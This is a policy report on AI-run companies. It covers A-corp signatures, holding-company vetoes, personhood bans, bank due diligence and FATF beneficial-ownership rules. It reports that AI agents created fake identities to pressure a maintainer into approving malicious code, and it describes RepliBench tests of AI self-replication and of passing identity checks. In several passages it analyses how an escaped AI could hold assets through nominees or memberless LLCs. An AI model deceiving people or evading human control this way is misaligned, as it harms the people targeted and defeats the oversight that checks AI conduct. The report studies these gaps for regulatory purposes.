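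The A-corp proposal also addresses how anyone dealing with an agent can tell whose it is, a problem that Delaware's draft hardly touches. Each A-corp would have a private key, a secret code that produces digital signatures no one else can forge. A national registry would hold the matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one. When an agent tried to pay a supplier, the supplier's software would check the signature against the registry in a fraction of a second. Browsers already verify secure websites in much the same way.

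The AI in charge could give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100 or reading network settings without changing them. Anything signed with a valid key would count as the A-corp's own act. The company could not argue that an agent had exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise that agent as a separate entity.

Arbel and colleagues call the link from an act to a responsible human "thin" identity. Their more ambitious aim is "thick" identity, which means picking out an AI system as a lasting actor with its own goals, so that penalties can influence it directly. This is difficult because AI systems can copy themselves, merge and disappear. The proposed solution relies on control of property. An AI that needs an A-corp's money and computing power to pursue its goals has good reason to share the key only with systems that have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues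 expect A-corps that share the key carelessly to lose their assets and disappear, and the survivors to behave like single actors that avoid lawsuits to protect their resources.

The argument is ingenious but untested, and it assumes that the AI values what the company will own next year. Future wealth would not deter a system that could get everything it wanted from one large theft, or one that expected its owner to take the profits. The paper concedes in a footnote that an owner might empty the company and close it. It answers the fear of a sudden betrayal by arguing that legal wealth makes going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps would have their own reasons to resist a rogue.

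The paper's approach to enforcement is more realistic than Delaware's. It predicts that voluntary registration will fail, partly because pedestrians do not choose the vehicles that hit them and partly because some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. It therefore proposes eventually requiring agents to register and businesses to check them, and possibly making businesses that fail to check jointly liable.

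Two gaps would remain. AI agents would have to show a signature but people acting for themselves would not, so an agent that passed as human by email could avoid showing one. And the registry could prove that Boris was an A-corp's recorded owner without revealing that he was following instructions.

### A holding company with a veto

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes a two-company structure under existing European company law. An AI system would run the daily business of an operating company, which can own assets and sign contracts. A holding company would own the operating company, serve as its director, and have the power to veto decisions or shut the system down. A human with fiduciary duties would control the holding company. Brensing, an independent researcher, favours Cyprus or Malta because they let one company be the director of another, and reports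 that a Cyprus pilot is under development.

The operating company's articles would bind it to a purpose and ban some activities, such as weapons work. It would publish quarterly reports, have a yearly outside audit and keep tamper-resistant logs of its significant decisions. A serious breach would suspend the AI's authority, and the holding company would take over. Outsiders would identify the AI only through the company it runs, since this structure has no equivalent of the A-corp's signature.

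Brensing describes the holding company as ultimately liable, but owning the operating company does not by itself make it liable for that company's debts. The paper relies on courts to disregard the separation between the two companies when someone has used the structure to evade the law, and courts do so sparingly. Unless the holding company gave a guarantee, a victim could be limited to the operating company's assets, with another company between them and the human controller.

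The purpose clause is also odd for a safety measure. Half of the profits would go to research, legal work and political advocacy, including advocacy for the possible recognition of artificial entities, and the operating company would keep the other half, partly to expand its capabilities. Brensing openly favors cooperation between humans and AI systems over human dominance. Someone mainly worried about a hostile AI would hesitate to give it money for growth and lobbying. The veto matters more than the purpose clause, but it works only if the person holding it reads the reports.

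| | Delaware AIC | A-corp | Two-tier company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | One member, which must be a Delaware entity during the test | Identifiable humans on a public record | A holding company that a human controls |
| Required human role | Representative of the member | Owner | Controller with a veto and a shutdown power |
| How outsiders identify the AI | Company name, registration number, disclosures | Digital signature that a registry confirms | Company registration |
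| Owner's liability | Limited while the AIC has enough capital | Limited, but courts may look past the company | On the holding company in theory, doubtful in practice |
| Status | Draft bill | Academic proposal | Pilot under development |

### Laws against AI personhood

In all three proposals, the company is the legal person and the AI system runs it. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* goes further and defends making future self-aware AI systems legal persons, so that they could be directors or members in their own right. Several American legislatures have tried to rule out legal personhood for AI.

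A 2022 Idaho statute provides that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood" in the state, and applies the same rule to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, land, plants and bodies of water, among other things. These lists suggest that legislators were thinking at least as much about campaigns to give rivers and lakes legal rights as about software.

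Neither law applies to a company that an AI system merely controls. When an LLC's operating agreement gives effect to a program's decisions, the LLC owns the warehouse. The LLC is already a legal person, so the program needs no legal status of its own. A lawyer could argue that this arrangement recognises AI personhood in substance, but the same reasoning would also apply to any company that lets software set its prices.

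The statutes might cause more trouble for a Delaware AIC. The draft counts an AI agent as a "person" when it serves as manager, and binds the agent itself to the operating agreement. Such a manager would be a legal person under Bayern's broad definition, so an opponent in a Utah court could ask the judge not to recognise it. The judge could probably avoid the issue by recognising the AIC, which is a company, and treating the manager's acts as the company's.

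Ohio's House Bill 469, which State Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, targets AI-run companies much more directly. As introduced, it would deny AI systems personhood, bar them from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, and void any such appointment. It would also not recognise them as entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property. Assets associated with an AI system would belong to the people or organisations responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

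Despite the word "controlling", the provision concerns what the law will recognise an AI system as, and a program can direct an LLC without that recognition. The rule on assets has a similar gap. It lets an organisation be the responsible party, so an LLC that operates the program running it would be responsible for that program and would keep the property.

The bill's ban on AI managers has more force. It would stop an Ohio company from formally appointing an AI agent, and if Ohio's courts applied it to companies from other states, it would void the central feature of an AIC. The courts might not apply it that way, because the law of the state of formation normally governs who manages a company. The ban might also cover an operating agreement that defers to a program without giving it a title, because a judge could count that as one of the similar roles the bill mentions. A human manager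 who took instructions from an AI system would fully comply with the bill's wording. Wyoming's rule for blockchain-run organisations would be a better model for Ohio, because it depends on whether a human is in control, not on what the software is called.

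## Getting and keeping a bank account

For an AI system, opening a bank account is harder than registering an LLC. Most American states register an LLC without learning who owns it, but a bank has to identify human beings before it opens an account. A company needs a way to pay people and receive money, and landlords, employees and tax offices usually expect it to have a bank account.

Since 11 May 2018, American banks have had to find out who owns or controls their corporate customers, under a rule written by the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) explains that banks previously did not have to know this, which let criminals and corrupt officials use the financial system anonymously. The rule is part of customer due diligence, the checks by which a bank establishes who its customer is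 and who owns or controls it.

### The two-part test

In the United States, banks, credit unions, mutual funds, and brokers in securities and commodities must identify a company's beneficial owners under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*. These are each individual who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of the company, and one individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" it, such as a chief executive, a treasurer or an LLC's managing member. No more than four people can each own 25%, so every company has between one and five beneficial owners under the rule.

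A bank must add up a person's indirect holdings in a company to see whether they reach 25%. In an example from FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs*, Betty owns 20% of a company through one parent company and 16⅔% through another, for a total of 36⅔%, so the bank must identify her. Carl and Diane each own only 16⅔%, through the second parent, so the bank doesn't have to identify them.

The person who opens the account, who need not be an owner, certifies the beneficial owners' names to the best of his or her knowledge. The bank records each beneficial owner's name, date of birth, address and government identification number, then verifies the person's identity. It does not have to investigate the ownership structure. It may rely on what the company's representative tells it unless it knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on the information.

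This test works poorly when ownership is circular. In the earlier example of two LLCs that own each other, Clara held only 1% of one of them, yet tracing the shares through showed that she ultimately owned both. Read literally, the words "directly or indirectly" make her a beneficial owner. The bank would learn this only if the person filling in the form had calculated her indirect share.

A larger weakness is that FinCEN makes the company responsible for identifying its ultimate owners and not "nominees" or "straw men". A company that presented Boris, a paid nominee, as its real owner would be breaking the rule. But a bank that checked Boris's passport and had no reason for suspicion would have done everything the rule requires, even though a passport doesn't show whether he makes the decisions.

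### When the company has no owner

A memberless LLC has nobody to report under the ownership test, but this alone does not keep it from getting an account. The rule covers owners of 25% or more, "if any", because many ordinary companies have no owner that large. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that American bank examiners use, confirms that a bank need not identify an owner in that case, though the bank must still identify one individual under the control test.

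| Company | Ownership test | Control test |
|---|---|---|
| LLC that Clara owns and runs | Clara | Clara |
| Memberless LLC | Nobody | One human |
| Two LLCs that own each other, with no human stake | Nobody | One human |
| Company whose shares a purpose trust holds through a trust company | No human, though the bank should identify the trust company | One human |
| Nonprofit corporation | Does not apply | One human |

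Whether a memberless LLC could truthfully name a person in control depends on what its staff do. FinCEN expects this person to be a high-level official who is responsible for how the organisation runs and has access to information about its daily operations. If a program makes every decision and the human staff only carry out its orders, none of them fits that description. Anyone who named one of them as the person in control would be giving the bank false information, which can be a federal crime if done knowingly.

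However, the person a company names under the rule needs significant responsibility but not final authority. A program could direct its LLC to hire a treasurer, Maria, who actually managed the company's money and suppliers. The company could then truthfully name her, even though the program could dismiss her the next month. So the rule excludes only those ownerless AI-run companies in which no human holds a senior post. In the others, it gives investigators a person to question.

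Banks may set stricter requirements than the rule, and they are generally free to turn a customer away. A bank that read the operating agreement of Maria's company would find that software makes the decisions and nobody owns the business, and its compliance staff could easily decide the account was not worth the risk. An American company also needs a tax number, and since 2019 the Internal Revenue Service has required nearly every applicant to name an individual as the responsible party.

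### After the account is open

Even after a bank opens an account, it must understand what the account is for, watch for suspicious transactions and report them. American law forbids the bank to tell the customer about such a report, so an AI system could use an account for months without learning that investigators were examining its payments. The bank can also close the account, and the company would then have to apply to another bank, which might ask why it left the first.

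After an account is opened, FinCEN does not require banks to update ownership information routinely. A bank must do so when its normal monitoring reveals something that bears on the customer's risk, such as a possible change of owner. If Clara opened an account for her storage company in January 2026 and withdrew as a member on 1 March, leaving the LLC with no members, the bank's file would still name her. The company would probably have had to promise to report such a change, but after her withdrawal the bank would depend on the program to do so.

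### The changes of 2026

American banks used to have to repeat the two-part test each time a company opened another account. On 13 February 2026, FinCEN allowed them to apply it only when a company opens its first account, when the bank learns facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and when the bank's own risk procedures require it. According to a summary of the order by the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, FinCEN thought the change was unlikely to undermine the system.

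The law firm WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) agrees, arguing that collecting the same information repeatedly has little value and annoys customers. That is surely right for most companies, but less clearly so for a company that has passed from a human to a program between its first account and its second, because the second application would have required someone to certify the ownership again. A dishonest representative could have repeated the old answer, but prosecutors could at least have used the false certificate.

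On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed to write this relief into the rule and make two other changes. One would state expressly that a bank may seek further information about a company's beneficial owners. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), which carries the Treasury's announcement, describes this as information that may help to reduce risk or address supervisors' concerns. WilmerHale says it includes immigration status and permission to work, where other risk factors justify the question. The other change would stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. The tax authorities issue individual taxpayer identification numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number.

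The two additions carry out the White House's *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System*, an executive order of May 2026 that, according to WilmerHale, linked illicit finance to unlawful immigration. The order also told regulators to consider stricter customer identification, with particular attention to identity cards issued by foreign consulates. The administration's reasons have little to do with anonymous companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the proposal would cut unnecessary burdens, give banks more flexibility and strengthen the fight against financial crime. The FDIC (2026), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, welcomed it because banks could concentrate on the greatest threats. WilmerHale calls the immigration provisions politically controversial and warns that Congress, the states or a later administration may examine banks' reasons for asking. Comments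 are due by 19 January 2027.

The three changes leave the two-part test as it is, and none is aimed at AI systems. The express permission to ask more could help a bank that suspected Boris of being a figurehead, but banks could already adopt stricter procedures, and the extra questions would be about people the company had chosen to name. Banks also have little to compare the answers with. Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, notes that the administration was preparing the rule after eliminating most companies' duty to report their owners to the government.

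### Europe and Britain

Banks in the European Union and the United Kingdom look first for a human who owns more than 25% of a company or controls it by other means. If they exhaust all possible means without finding one, they identify a senior manager instead. An EU regulation that applies from 10 July 2027 lowers the ownership threshold slightly, to 25% or more, and keeps the manager as the fallback. American banks always identify a manager. For a memberless company the result is much the same, because banks in both systems identify a human in a senior post. A British bank that cannot complete its checks must not take the customer.

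The European approach is better at identifying Anna as the person behind Boris, because "control by other means" can cover someone whose instructions a nominee follows, even if she holds no shares or office. It works less well when an AI system gives the instructions, because after a diligent search the bank might correctly conclude that no human instructs Boris and record him as the person in charge.

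### Remote customers, payment firms and stablecoins

Banks often never meet the owners of a corporate customer. FinCEN lets a bank verify an absent owner from a photocopy of an identity document, which the rules for people opening accounts in their own names do not allow. Owners in different cities therefore do not all have to visit a branch, but the bank's decision may rest on an image. The bank may also contact the owner or compare the details with other sources, choosing its methods according to risk.

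People who fight financial crime think AI is making such images much less reliable. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), which reports on a meeting of about 170 officials, bankers and other specialists in Vilnius in October, concludes that AI is defeating the identity checks firms use to accept new customers. The paper attributes no views to individual speakers and gives their figures without verification, so it is good evidence that the profession is alarmed but not of how often the checks fail.

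Many businesses now keep money with payment firms that are not banks. American money transmitters must generally register with FinCEN and run anti-money-laundering programmes, but they do not have to apply the two-part test. Such a firm keeps its customers' funds in an account at a bank, which may know little about the companies using the firm. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank may rely on another institution's ownership checks only if a federal financial regulator supervises that institution and it certifies its compliance every year.

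A program with a wallet can hold something close to dollars without a bank account by using stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose issuers promise to redeem them at a fixed price, usually one dollar. On 22 June 2026, FinCEN and four other American agencies proposed rules for how issuers identify their customers, in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026). Checks by issuers work best on people who buy coins from the issuer or redeem them there. Coins can pass through many wallets in between, and the Vilnius meeting complained that no institution is responsible for finding out who controls a wallet.

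In November FinCEN withdrew a broader, six-year-old proposal to collect more identifying information on payments across American borders and extend the requirement to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. An AI system could therefore hold and spend stablecoins with few identity checks, if the seller accepts them. To pay a landlord in dollars, it would usually have to convert them through an exchange, which also checks identities. The main issuers can freeze coins in a wallet that the authorities identify.

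### AI systems against identity checks

*RepliBench*, published in 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, is a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet and stay out of human control. One evaluation required a model, on its own, to get an invented person past a simple simulation of the identity checks that financial firms run on new customers. All seven leading models the institute tested failed it completely.

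They did far better elsewhere. The best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations. That is a lenient standard, since a model that succeeded on only 7% of independent attempts would meet it (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). Models handled cryptocurrency transactions well and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. The institute concluded that the models would face significant barriers in the traditional financial system "without human enablers".

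Better image generators had appeared after the tests, and the institute predicted that later models would do substantially better on the identity check. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that success across 11 of the 20 evaluations had risen from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models by the summer of 2025. The 60% is a combined score, so it does not show how either model would do on an identity check alone. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the gains came in controlled, simplified settings and that models were best at obtaining computing power and money.

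There appears to be no published test of this year's models against identity checks, so the 2025 failure is a poor guide to what they can do, especially as the institute expected rapid improvement. There is little doubt that AI systems are willing to invent people. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, reports that agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI created fake online identities during the institute's tests to press a software project's maintainer into approving malicious code. A false identity is much easier to maintain in an online discussion than at a bank that checks it against official documents and outside records. But a bank that accepts copies of documents from customers it never sees should not assume that an AI system cannot forge them.

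A human accomplice such as Boris could open the account without any forgery, using his own passport and face. Even a perfect identity check would let him through, so better detection of fakes would push an AI system towards nominees like him.

### Agents that spend their users' money

Most AI agents that spend money today use a human's account, so they don't need their own. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, and Fortune reports that the agents can make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Luna, the agent that runs the shop Andon Market, pays with a debit card that its human employers gave it. In both cases the bank's customer is a person or company that the bank has already identified, and that customer can disconnect the agent.

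The customer also answers for what the agent does. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that the principal, the person or firm an agent acts for, remains legally accountable. It proposes "Know Your Agent" checks, by which a firm would establish which legal person stands behind an agent, what the agent may spend and how to revoke its authority. The proposal assumes that there is a legal person to find, but for a memberless LLC the checks would find only the LLC, with no members behind it.

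Responsibility is less settled when an agent exceeds its instructions. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate. General law still applies but fits awkwardly. Suppose Clara tells her agent to buy printer ink for up to $60, and it buys a $900 printer with her debit card. American law protects consumers against electronic payments that another person makes without authority, but generally not if the consumer gave that person the card and had not yet told the bank to stop the payments. An AI agent is not a person, so the bank could argue that Clara made the payment herself. Even if a court treated the agent like a person, the bank could argue that she had given it the card. She would probably have to return the printer or seek her money from the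 agent's developer.

Some customers now send agents to open accounts for them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an organisation dealing with an agent does not know who the customer is, whether the customer authorised the agent, or whether it is the same agent the customer set up. The paper proposes a credential that records the agent's permissions and links it to a responsible legal person. The organisation's software could then refuse requests outside those permissions or refer them to the customer. Arbel and colleagues propose a similar check for companies that AI systems run, but acknowledge that the infrastructure for it does not yet exist. Until it does, a bank that receives an application from an agent has to find the human behind it and verify them as it would anyone else.

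## The international standard on who owns and controls companies

American, European and British banks must all look for the human beings behind a company because their governments have accepted the same international standard. The standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. The FATF now also works against the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It has 38 member countries and territories, including Russia, whose membership it suspended in 2023. Nine regional bodies apply the standard elsewhere, bringing the total to more than 200 jurisdictions.

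### How the standard binds

The standard consists of forty recommendations. They are not a treaty, and nobody can sue a government for ignoring them. Each country has to write them into its own law, and officials from other countries then inspect the result in a mutual evaluation. The inspectors rate technical compliance, meaning whether the country has the laws that each recommendation requires, from compliant to non-compliant. They also rate effectiveness against eleven goals, from high to low. A country that has the required laws but doesn't enforce them can do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness.

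Evaluations take place about every six years, according to *FACT Sheets* from the American campaign group FACT Coalition, although the United States went ten years between its last two. In the new round, which has begun, inspectors give more weight to results, and each country receives a list of actions with deadlines (FATF, 2026).

Countries with serious weaknesses go on one of two public lists, which the FATF updates every February, June and October. Those on the "grey list", officially Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring, have agreed with the FATF on a plan to fix their problems. The FATF calls on all other countries to take precautions with those on the second list, which are Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

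Monaco joined the grey list in June 2024. NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026) reported in mid-October that the FATF considered Monaco's plan substantially complete. On 30 October the FATF removed it along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). ANI's *FATF Updates High-Risk Jurisdictions List* (2026) reported that Algeria and Namibia left in June, while Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq joined. Fewer than twenty places remain on the list, including the British Virgin Islands, which was added in June 2025 and where the law firm Mossack Fonseca had thousands of companies.

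Grey-listing hurts a country mainly because foreign banks and investors become warier, although the FATF does not ask them to apply stricter checks to grey-listed countries. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. That is a very large effect, and some of it may reflect problems that were already putting investors off.

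Some governments give the lists direct legal force. British firms must run enhanced checks on any customer established in a country on the call-for-action list, so a decision by the FATF can change a British bank's duties without a vote in Parliament. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that the British rule also covered grey-listed countries until 30 June 2026. British banks now have to judge for themselves whether a company from the British Virgin Islands is a high risk.

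### What governments must be able to find out

The FATF's Recommendation 24 covers companies and other legal persons. The FATF first set a standard on company ownership in 2003, tightened it in 2012 and rewrote it in March 2022. Its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023) explains the current version. Every country must ensure that its authorities can quickly get adequate, accurate and up-to-date ownership information. Information is adequate if it identifies the humans concerned and explains how they own or control the company. It is accurate only if somebody has verified it. To keep it up to date, the holder must correct it within a reasonable time after a change (the FATF's example is one month).

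Recommendation 24 now requires countries to use at least two sources of information, because evaluations had shown that countries did better when they combined several. A company must know who its beneficial owners are. A public body must also hold the information in a register, unless the country has an alternative that gives officials equally quick access. Countries should add other sources, such as banks' customer files, where the risk justifies it.

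In *FATF recommendation 24*, Open Ownership, a group that promotes ownership registers, welcomed the shift towards central registers but warned that its effect would depend on details the FATF had not yet settled. The most important of these is probably the permission to use an alternative, because it lets a government that dislikes registers avoid having one.

Having several sources of ownership information is useful because officials can notice when they conflict. When Clara withdrew from her storage company and left it to a program, the bank's file still named her as the owner. If the company had told a register that it had no owner, an official comparing the two records would have had reason to ask questions.

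Recommendation 24 also restricts bearer shares, which belong to whoever physically holds the certificate. Countries must ban new ones and require existing ones to be converted into registered shares or placed with a regulated custodian. An AI system would gain little from bearer shares anyway, because it would have to trust a human to keep the certificates.

The rules on nominees matter much more, because an AI system would often need a nominee. A country must prohibit nominee directors and shareholders, require them to disclose whom they act for, or license them and ensure that officials can learn who their clients are. But the FATF defines a nominator, the party who instructs a nominee, as an individual or a legal person, and an AI system is neither. If Boris takes orders from an AI system that has escaped its developer, he has no nominator to disclose, and a literal reader could conclude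 that he is not a nominee. If a firm had told its AI agent to hire him, the firm would be the nominator and the rule would work.

The 2022 revision extended countries' duties to cover foreign companies that have a "sufficient link" to them. A branch, staff, valuable property or a continuing relationship with a local bank can create such a link. Governments must assess the risks from these companies and take whatever steps they consider appropriate. The guidance suggests making foreign companies disclose their owners before they operate locally or buy significant assets, and requiring at least one resident human director. Under the standard, Japan could therefore regulate a software-run Delaware company that leased a warehouse in Osaka.

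Recommendation 25 covers trusts and similar arrangements. The FATF revised it in February 2023, and its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership and Transparency of Legal Arrangements* (2024) explains the changes. Trustees must hold information on the person who set up the trust, the trustees, the beneficiaries, any protector (someone with power to supervise the trustees) and anyone else with ultimate control. If one of these is a company, the trustees must look for the humans who own or control it.

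The standard's approach to trusts suits AI-run businesses better than its approach to companies, because it identifies people by their roles and doesn't require finding a dominant owner. If Clara put her company's shares into a purpose trust to keep a program running, the trust's records would have to name her as its founder even after she had given up all control. A company register that listed only current owners would no longer include her after she withdrew.

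### The definition of a beneficial owner

The FATF's definition of a beneficial owner covers whoever ultimately owns or controls a customer, the person on whose behalf someone conducts a transaction, and anyone who exercises "ultimate effective control" over a company or trust. A beneficial owner must be human: "Only a natural person can be an ultimate beneficial owner."

A bank that follows the standard first looks for humans with a controlling ownership interest. Countries may set an ownership threshold of up to 25% for this, and the FATF suggests a lower one for riskier kinds of company. If nobody qualifies, or if the bank doubts that the apparent owner is the real one, it looks for a human who controls the company by other means. Examples are shares with extra votes, the power to appoint most of the senior managers, the terms of a loan, or influence over a relative who owns the shares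 on paper. If that search also fails, the bank identifies the senior managing official.

The bank must record the senior manager as holding that position, not as the beneficial owner. The FATF says this fallback does not change the definition of a beneficial owner. If a file names only a senior manager, the bank therefore did not identify a beneficial owner.

The FATF expects governments to collect information on people who control a company by means other than ownership, even if somebody else holds a large block of shares. The checks for ownership and control are therefore not strictly successive steps. But the FATF concedes that informal control is harder to detect and will rarely show up in routine collection.

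### Three companies

Suppose that Anna owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 40% of a hotel company. Her indirect share of the hotel company is

0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

or 24%, just under a 25% threshold. A country with a 20% threshold would count her as a beneficial owner straight away.

She may also count under the higher threshold, because her control over votes is not reduced at each company in the chain, as her share of the profit is. Anna's 60% of the holding company lets her decide how it casts its 40% of the votes in the hotel company. If hundreds of small investors own the other 60% of the hotel company and only half of those shares vote, the holding company casts 40 of every 70 votes, or 57%. Anna can then choose the hotel company's board, which makes her a beneficial owner through control. If a single rival owns the other 60%, Anna does not control the hotel company, and the rival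 is its beneficial owner.

If five people each own 20% of a company, none of them qualifies as a beneficial owner through their shares under a 25% threshold. Countries may combine the holdings of shareholders who act together, so three who had agreed to vote as a bloc would have 60%. If there were no such agreement and nobody controlled the company by other means, the bank would record the senior manager. The FATF notes that a 20% threshold would make all five beneficial owners, but that a company with six shareholders could still have none.

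If *n* shareholders own equal stakes, each holds 100/*n* per cent, so it takes five of them to get below a 25% threshold, eleven to get below 10% and 21 to get below 5%. A human who hides behind nominees gains nothing legally by adding more of them, because shares that nominees hold for someone count as that person's own. The difficulty there is finding the human. By contrast, in Bayern's LLC with 1,000 paid members and a program in charge, each member could truthfully report owning 0.1%. No workable threshold would be low enough to include them, and since none of them controls the company, naming them all would reveal little about how it makes decisions.

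The third company is Clara's storage business after her withdrawal, assuming that a memberless LLC is valid. Nobody owns it, so the bank looks for a human who controls it by other means. The program makes every decision, but it doesn't count because it is not a natural person. Clara would count if she had kept the power to rewrite the operating agreement or replace the program, because the guidance treats similar powers over partnerships as a form of control. The firm that supplies the AI model could cut off the service, but that probably would not amount to control. The FATF says that a bank rarely controls a company merely by lending to it, and a supplier is in much the same position.

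If Clara kept no such power, the bank would instead record a senior manager, such as Maria, the treasurer. If the company had no human staff, the bank would have no one to record.

The FATF does not seem to have expected this outcome. A note to the definition says that the ultimate beneficial owner "is always one or more natural persons" and that the later steps are for banks that cannot verify who those people are. Under the standard, a missing owner is thus one the bank has failed to find, so an AI-run company that truthfully reported having no human owner would look the same as a company hiding a criminal.

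The guidance covers legal persons that have no owners, such as foundations, by directing officials to the founders, the beneficiaries and the board. That works because a foundation's board consists of people. Critics who want a broader definition would also limit it to human beings. Tax Justice Network's *Glossary Proposals to reform Recommendation 25* (2022) would have included people who benefit, or may benefit, from a company. That change would help identify a human who let an AI system run a business and collected the profits, but it would not help if the profits stayed inside the company.

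The FATF appears to have published nothing about companies that AI systems control. Its February 2026 meeting approved publications on cyber-enabled fraud and on virtual assets, its term for cryptocurrencies and similar tokens. The closest precedent is its 2021 guidance on virtual assets, which discusses programs that let people trade or lend tokens without a company in between. In that guidance, the FATF says the software is not a regulated business, but people who keep control or sufficient influence over it may be running one. Where nobody has such control or influence, it suggests that governments consider requiring a regulated firm to take part.

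A government could apply the same approach to companies by requiring any company that reports no beneficial owner to appoint a licensed firm, as Cayman Islands foundation companies already must. The firm would answer for the company's records and lose its licence if they were false. This would work only if the definition of a beneficial owner allowed a company to report that it has none.

### How many countries comply

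Countries have adopted the FATF's rules much faster than they have made them work. In a 2022 review, the FATF judged 76% of countries technically compliant, up from 36% in 2012, but only 21% effective, according to the cryptocurrency news site CoinGeek.

Only 9% of countries were effective at preventing the misuse of companies and trusts, the lowest figure for any of the eleven goals, and fewer than half were compliant or largely compliant with Recommendation 24. The FATF reported that in many countries nobody collected or properly verified the beneficial owner's name at any point in a company's life. Those ratings came from evaluations under the older, easier version of the recommendation. The new round of evaluations has produced too few reports to compare with the old one. The FATF published the first two in December 2025 and adopted those on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February 2026.

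### The United States

The United States matters most for AI-run companies because the legal argument for a company with no human behind it rests mainly on American LLC statutes. FATF (2026) evaluated the country's measures as they stood during a visit in March and published its report on 1 December. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) identifies corporate transparency and the regulation of professionals outside finance as weaknesses in an otherwise mature system.

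*FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion piece by a writer on offshore finance, quotes the report at length. The report rated the United States highly or substantially effective on nine of the eleven goals, with strengths in financial intelligence, sanctions and the recovery of criminal assets. It gave the lowest rating to the other two, ownership transparency and the supervision of non-financial professionals, and both matter to an AI system looking for a company. Lawyers, accountants and formation agents in the United States still have no comprehensive duties against money laundering, which fits Findley and colleagues' finding that American formation agents were lax.

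FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) had also rated American ownership transparency low, finding that "serious gaps" in the law kept officials from getting accurate information in time. Congress then passed a law requiring most companies to report their owners. In response, FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the country's rating on Recommendation 24 from non-compliant to largely compliant. The new report lowers it to partially compliant, after the Treasury exempted American companies from the law.

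Some of that fall may reflect the stricter text of the revised recommendation. But the assessors also criticised the exemption directly and, in a passage that Pycraft quotes, found that it had no clear justification based on risk. They estimated that 11,667 foreign companies a year would have to report, whereas the original law was meant to cover 32 million companies. The first figure is annual and the second appears to be a total, so the ratio is not exact, but the new requirement clearly covers only a tiny fraction of the companies that the old one did, and it excludes LLCs formed in Wyoming or Delaware.

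The assessors accepted that American investigators can identify owners in complex cases. But they objected that ownership information is scattered and slow to obtain, partly because state registries generally do not collect it. This makes it hard to look for suspicious companies before a crime comes to light. Such a system would miss an AI-run company that had attracted no complaint.

On 6 November the Treasury announced the evaluation under a headline about the FATF recognising the effectiveness of the American system. That fairly describes most of the report, but not the part on ownership. In June the OECD had also asked the United States to make accurate ownership information available, as Bloomberg Law's *OECD Asks US for Progress on Beneficial Ownership Information* (2026) reported.

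The low ratings put the United States in enhanced follow-up, the more intensive of two tracks on which countries report back to the FATF. It is not on the grey list, which is for countries whose systems are weak overall. Banks would probably be less wary of a grey-listed United States than of a grey-listed Monaco, since few international banks could do without dollars. The FATF's pressure is therefore weakest on the country whose company law is most permissive toward software.

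The report gives the United States three years to complete a set of priority actions, including making ownership information on domestic companies promptly available to federal authorities and ending the exemption for American owners. The Treasury made that exemption permanent in August, after the assessors' visit, so it would have to reverse a rule it recently finalized.

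## Beneficial-ownership registers in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

The FATF wants officials to be able to look up a company's owners instead of having to ask one bank after another. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all passed laws between 2015 and 2021 that made companies report their beneficial owners to a register. The United States has since stopped collecting this information from its own companies, and the EU has restricted who may see it. The UK lets anyone search its register and has begun to check that the people listed in it exist. All three laws define a beneficial owner as a human being, so a company controlled by a program fits none of them well.

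### What the Corporate Transparency Act required

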